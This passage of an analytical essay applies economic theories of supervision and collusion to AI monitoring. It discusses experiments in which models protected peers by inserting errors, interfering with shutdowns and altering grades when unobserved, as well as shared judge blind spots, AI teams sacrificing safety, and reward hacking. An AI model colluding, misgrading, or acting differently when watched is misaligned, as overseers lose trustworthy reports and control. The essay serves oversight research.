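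Suppose a shortcut adds 10 points to the system's reward and being caught subtracts 30. If the monitor catches half of all shortcuts, the average penalty is 15 points and training discourages them. But if further training makes shortcuts harder to spot and the monitor catches only a fifth, the average penalty drops to 6 points and training now encourages them. The developer would then need a penalty of more than 50 points to discourage shortcuts, and a larger penalty also increases the gain from avoiding detection.

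The plant in Ortner and Chassang's model makes the same calculation when it decides whether to dump waste, but its chance of being caught is fixed. In Baum's analysis, an AI system's chance of being caught can fall as training continues, so more training can make the system less safe. A better monitor helps for a while, but Baum expects a continuing contest between monitoring and evasion, in which even one failure by developers may be too harmful to accept. Separate training in good behaviour may also be insufficient, because a system that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during that training.

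Baum offers this as an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model acted against safety instructions it appeared to understand. The argument shows that reward could produce such behaviour, but showing that it did so here would require tracing the attack back through the model's training. Google's run is better evidence for the general mechanism, since the penalty there came with fewer admissions and more signs of shortcuts.

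### Silence without a bribe

A human supervisor can have reasons to be lenient with an AI system. A safety team may use the same system for its own programming, and a damaging report could leave the team without it for weeks. The system might also give agreeable answers that make people like and trust it. These favours take the system almost no effort, so the transfer cost λf may give the developer little protection. As in Agrell and Gautier's soft capture, nobody has to propose a deal, and the team may not notice that it has received a favour.

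The bonus is the more doubtful part of the theory when the monitor is an AI model, because a model has no income to spend and no career to protect. The closest equivalent is reward during training, which may shape the monitor's later behavior but gives the developer nothing to offer once the monitor is deployed.

A monitor may also prefer that the system escape detection. Let s be the bonus for reporting, measured in whatever the monitor values, and let v be the value it places on the system going unreported. To prevent silence, the developer then needs

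(1 + λf)(s − v) ≥ stake

In Laffont and Tirole's model v is zero, so with a stake of 10 and λf = 1, a bonus of 5 is enough. If v is 8, the bonus has to be 13. If the developer then cuts all contact between the supervisor and the supervised system, so that no favour can pass, a supervisor with v = 0 no longer needs a bonus, but one with v = 8 still needs a bonus of 8. If that supervisor gives no weight to the bonus, no bonus will work.

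A developer can change v directly by training the monitor to have different preferences, whereas a legislature can choose its officials but not change their preferences. Baum's warning applies to this training too, since the monitor might behave as intended only in situations that resemble those it was trained on.

Experiments suggest that v can be above zero. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, research led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested whether models would protect another model when nobody had asked them to. Every model tested did, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their misbehaviour included deliberately putting errors in their answers and interfering with shutdowns.

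Some of these tests made one model the critic of another, a role close to the monitor's. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the critic in some cases appeared to grade its peer accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores when it thought they were not. No one had bribed the critic, and Song told Fortune that the instructions never mentioned protecting the peer. Song said the models had learned of the relationship from documents in their environment.

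These tests were staged, and although all the models did this at least sometimes, the results do not show how often a monitor in actual use would. They also do not establish a motive. The models may, for example, have been copying patterns of loyalty from human writing without any real sympathy. Whatever the motive, the developer receives a false grade.

Random audits, a remedy from the theory, are also weaker when the critic's behavior depends on whether it is being watched. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, they deter an internal auditor because he cannot tell which of his reports the external auditor will check. A monitor that can tell when people are checking its work can pass every check and still fail to report at other times.

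### Mistakes in common

A monitor can also approve bad work because it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are in this respect. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

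κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

For a simple case, take two models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

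of the questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, compared with 1 percent for unrelated models. A monitor that judged the system's answers by its own would miss 55 percent of the system's errors instead of 10 percent, although it is as accurate as before.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects quality, since a good model resembles a good judge. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for individual judges. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's,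 even though the Llama model scored 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A developer that uses a competitor's model as its monitor may therefore gain less independence than it expects. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two differed. These results are correlations from models available by early 2025, and the questions tested knowledge and reasoning. A monitor looking for sabotage might have different blind spots. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors, starts from the premise that they may have systematic biases and that their reliability is still poorly understood.

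Shared mistakes and collusion can both produce an undeserved pass, but they produce different patterns of error. A judge that relies on its own wrong beliefs will also reject correct answers that contradict them, and it will make the same errors whether or not anyone is watching. Shared mistakes therefore cannot explain why the critics in Song's experiments changed their scores when they thought they were unobserved, but they are a good explanation for the leniency of the judges in Goel's study, who had nothing to gain from it. A bonus for finding faults would do little to improve a judge that shares the mistakes it is meant to catch, because it cannot tell that it has missed any.

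Adding a second monitor of the same kind would not help much either. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, two supervisors deter each other from lying because a truthful report exposes a false one. Two monitors that miss the same problems would agree, and the developer would take their agreement as confirmation.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Misbehaviour can also go unreported because each model leaves reporting to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude models with teams of nine copies, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the models had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because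 treating a patient cost $4,000 and more than a quarter of the test patients had sepsis.

The teams gave up more safety than the single models did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single model's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. So a developer cannot predict how a team will behave from its members' capability or from the same team's results on another task.

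Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Team members tested the finished software less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over the models, and how much of that advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

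| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

For the single model, the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the advantage. The specification, by contrast, apparently just made each programmer more cautious, and it did not make the team test more.

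The adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison of arrangements, because the researchers set the arrangements but not the models' behaviour. Runs in which a model fixed a problem may have gone better partly for other reasons. Another Claude model also labelled the behaviours in each transcript with access to the run's outcome. For the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

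The experiment matters for the theory because the team members had no conflicting goals. Review still did not reliably close the gap, whether it was done by separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager, and even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Someone who saw only the result might have suspected that the reviewers were covering for their colleagues.

In Srinivasan's teams, the work was divided and nobody looked at the whole. The most reliable fix combined the written specification with one safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. This also conflicts with Laffont and Martimort's remedy, which divides information between regulators so that none has much to offer a firm in return for a bribe. A single lead makes sense for a team whose members all want a safe result. If the lead and the team shared an aim that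 conflicted with the developer's, the same authority would let the lead hide problems across the entire project.

### Borrowing from economics and law

Several papers apply ideas about human misconduct to AI. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists have already described much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Their argument about hidden information is persuasive. When one model delegates work to others, it lacks access to some of their inputs, cannot interpret the internal numbers that determine their behaviour, and may have access to only part of their reasoning.

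Rauba and colleagues' account of incentives is less convincing. Their example is a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. A $100 bonus for a good find persuades him to make an effort and raises the employer's average profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The example works because the miner wants money and dislikes effort. Anyone applying it to a language model must first specify what would serve as a reward for the model and how much of it the developer can provide. Rauba and colleagues also make the supervising model the principal, so their framework has no separate supervisor that might act against the principal's interests.

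In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest AI versions of the tools that governments use against cartels, including fines, leniency for the first member to confess, audits and staff rotation. For fines, they cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. A penalty for charging above the market average reduced this collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it.

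The programs in that simulation were still learning, and the penalty was built directly into the reward they were learning to maximise. The penalty also depended on prices, which anyone could see. A monitor that stays silent leaves no such public record, and penalising only the visible signs of collusion could produce the result Google got, in which the behaviour increased while its visible signs decreased.

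Leniency has a similar weakness. The truck maker MAN had an obvious reason to reveal a European cartel, since doing so spared it a fine of around €1.2 billion. A developer would have to give a model such a reason through training. Idowu and colleagues recognise two further problems. Investigators may be unable to identify which model, or which part of its training, produced a collusive result. A developer can also copy or slightly modify a penalised model, making it unclear whether the penalty still applies to anyone. Most of their cases involve competitors who agree to keep prices up, so they provide little evidence about supervisors who protect the party they supervise.

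*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring models are vulnerable to the same risks as the models they monitor, and that a failure could do widespread damage if monitoring has led people to rely more on AI. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature avoids this danger because it knows how corruptible its agency is and ignores worthless reports. A developer that overestimates its monitor may give an AI system more freedom than it would without one.

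Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the extreme case of an AI that holds public authority and is far more capable than people. He argues that the principal-agent relationship could then invert, since the AI would understand its principal much better than the principal understood it. Courts, audits and the power to dismiss are separate checks on today's officials, but all depend on people being able to judge what the official did, so they would weaken together if people lost that ability. The argument is philosophical and concerns a system that does not exist. Goel's results point to a milder version of the problem, in which several monitors provide less protection than their number suggests.

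### Remedies that carry over

Lowering the stake works for AI systems as it does for utilities, because it reduces the gain from any form of concealment. Google's policy of not penalising written reasoning is an example. The model is not penalised for mentioning a shortcut, so the monitor can still use the reasoning as evidence. However, the developer cannot use the reasoning to train the shortcut away. The legislature in Laffont and Tirole's model makes a similar sacrifice when it weakens a firm's incentives. Limited training against the reasoning may still be acceptable, since OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that including a monitor's verdict in the training reward could improve behaviour if they did not take the training too far.

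If models protect other models from shutdown, developers could try storing retired models instead of deleting them. This would help only if models are less protective when the other model will be stored rather than deleted.

Hard information from an independent source, such as a network log that the system cannot alter, is also just as useful whether the monitor is disloyal, mistaken or inattentive. AISI does not recommend any single source of such evidence, but notes that developers use traditional security and network monitoring alongside AI monitors.

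After the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation group METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had to use AI to analyse them and wondered whether that AI had told the truth about the models under investigation. The work cost about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold. METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating for the means to analyse the evidence.

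False alarms can keep reviewers from getting to good evidence. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking in such logs, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If human reviewers had time for only 1,000 of those 5,000 alarms and could not tell which were more serious, they would confirm about 400 real cases. For the developer, the effective p would then fall from 98 percent to about 20 percent. The auditors also caught 71 to 81 percent of cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but the researchers had constructed all of those cases.

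Outsiders can check the monitors, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about the monitors, such as that they cover every internal use of AI, would detect a system running out of control, and can be trusted. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. Evaluators who work inside a company for long may grow close to it, so the concerns above about access and future jobs apply to them too.

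Keeping relationships short works only partly as a safeguard for AI systems. A system that remembers nothing between tasks cannot return a favour later, which removes Tirole's main reason for expecting secret bargains to be kept. But the models in Song's experiments learned about their peers from documents, so a developer would also have to clear the files that the monitor and the system share. Replacing the monitor with another copy of the same model achieves little if its leniency comes from training, because the new copy has had the same training.
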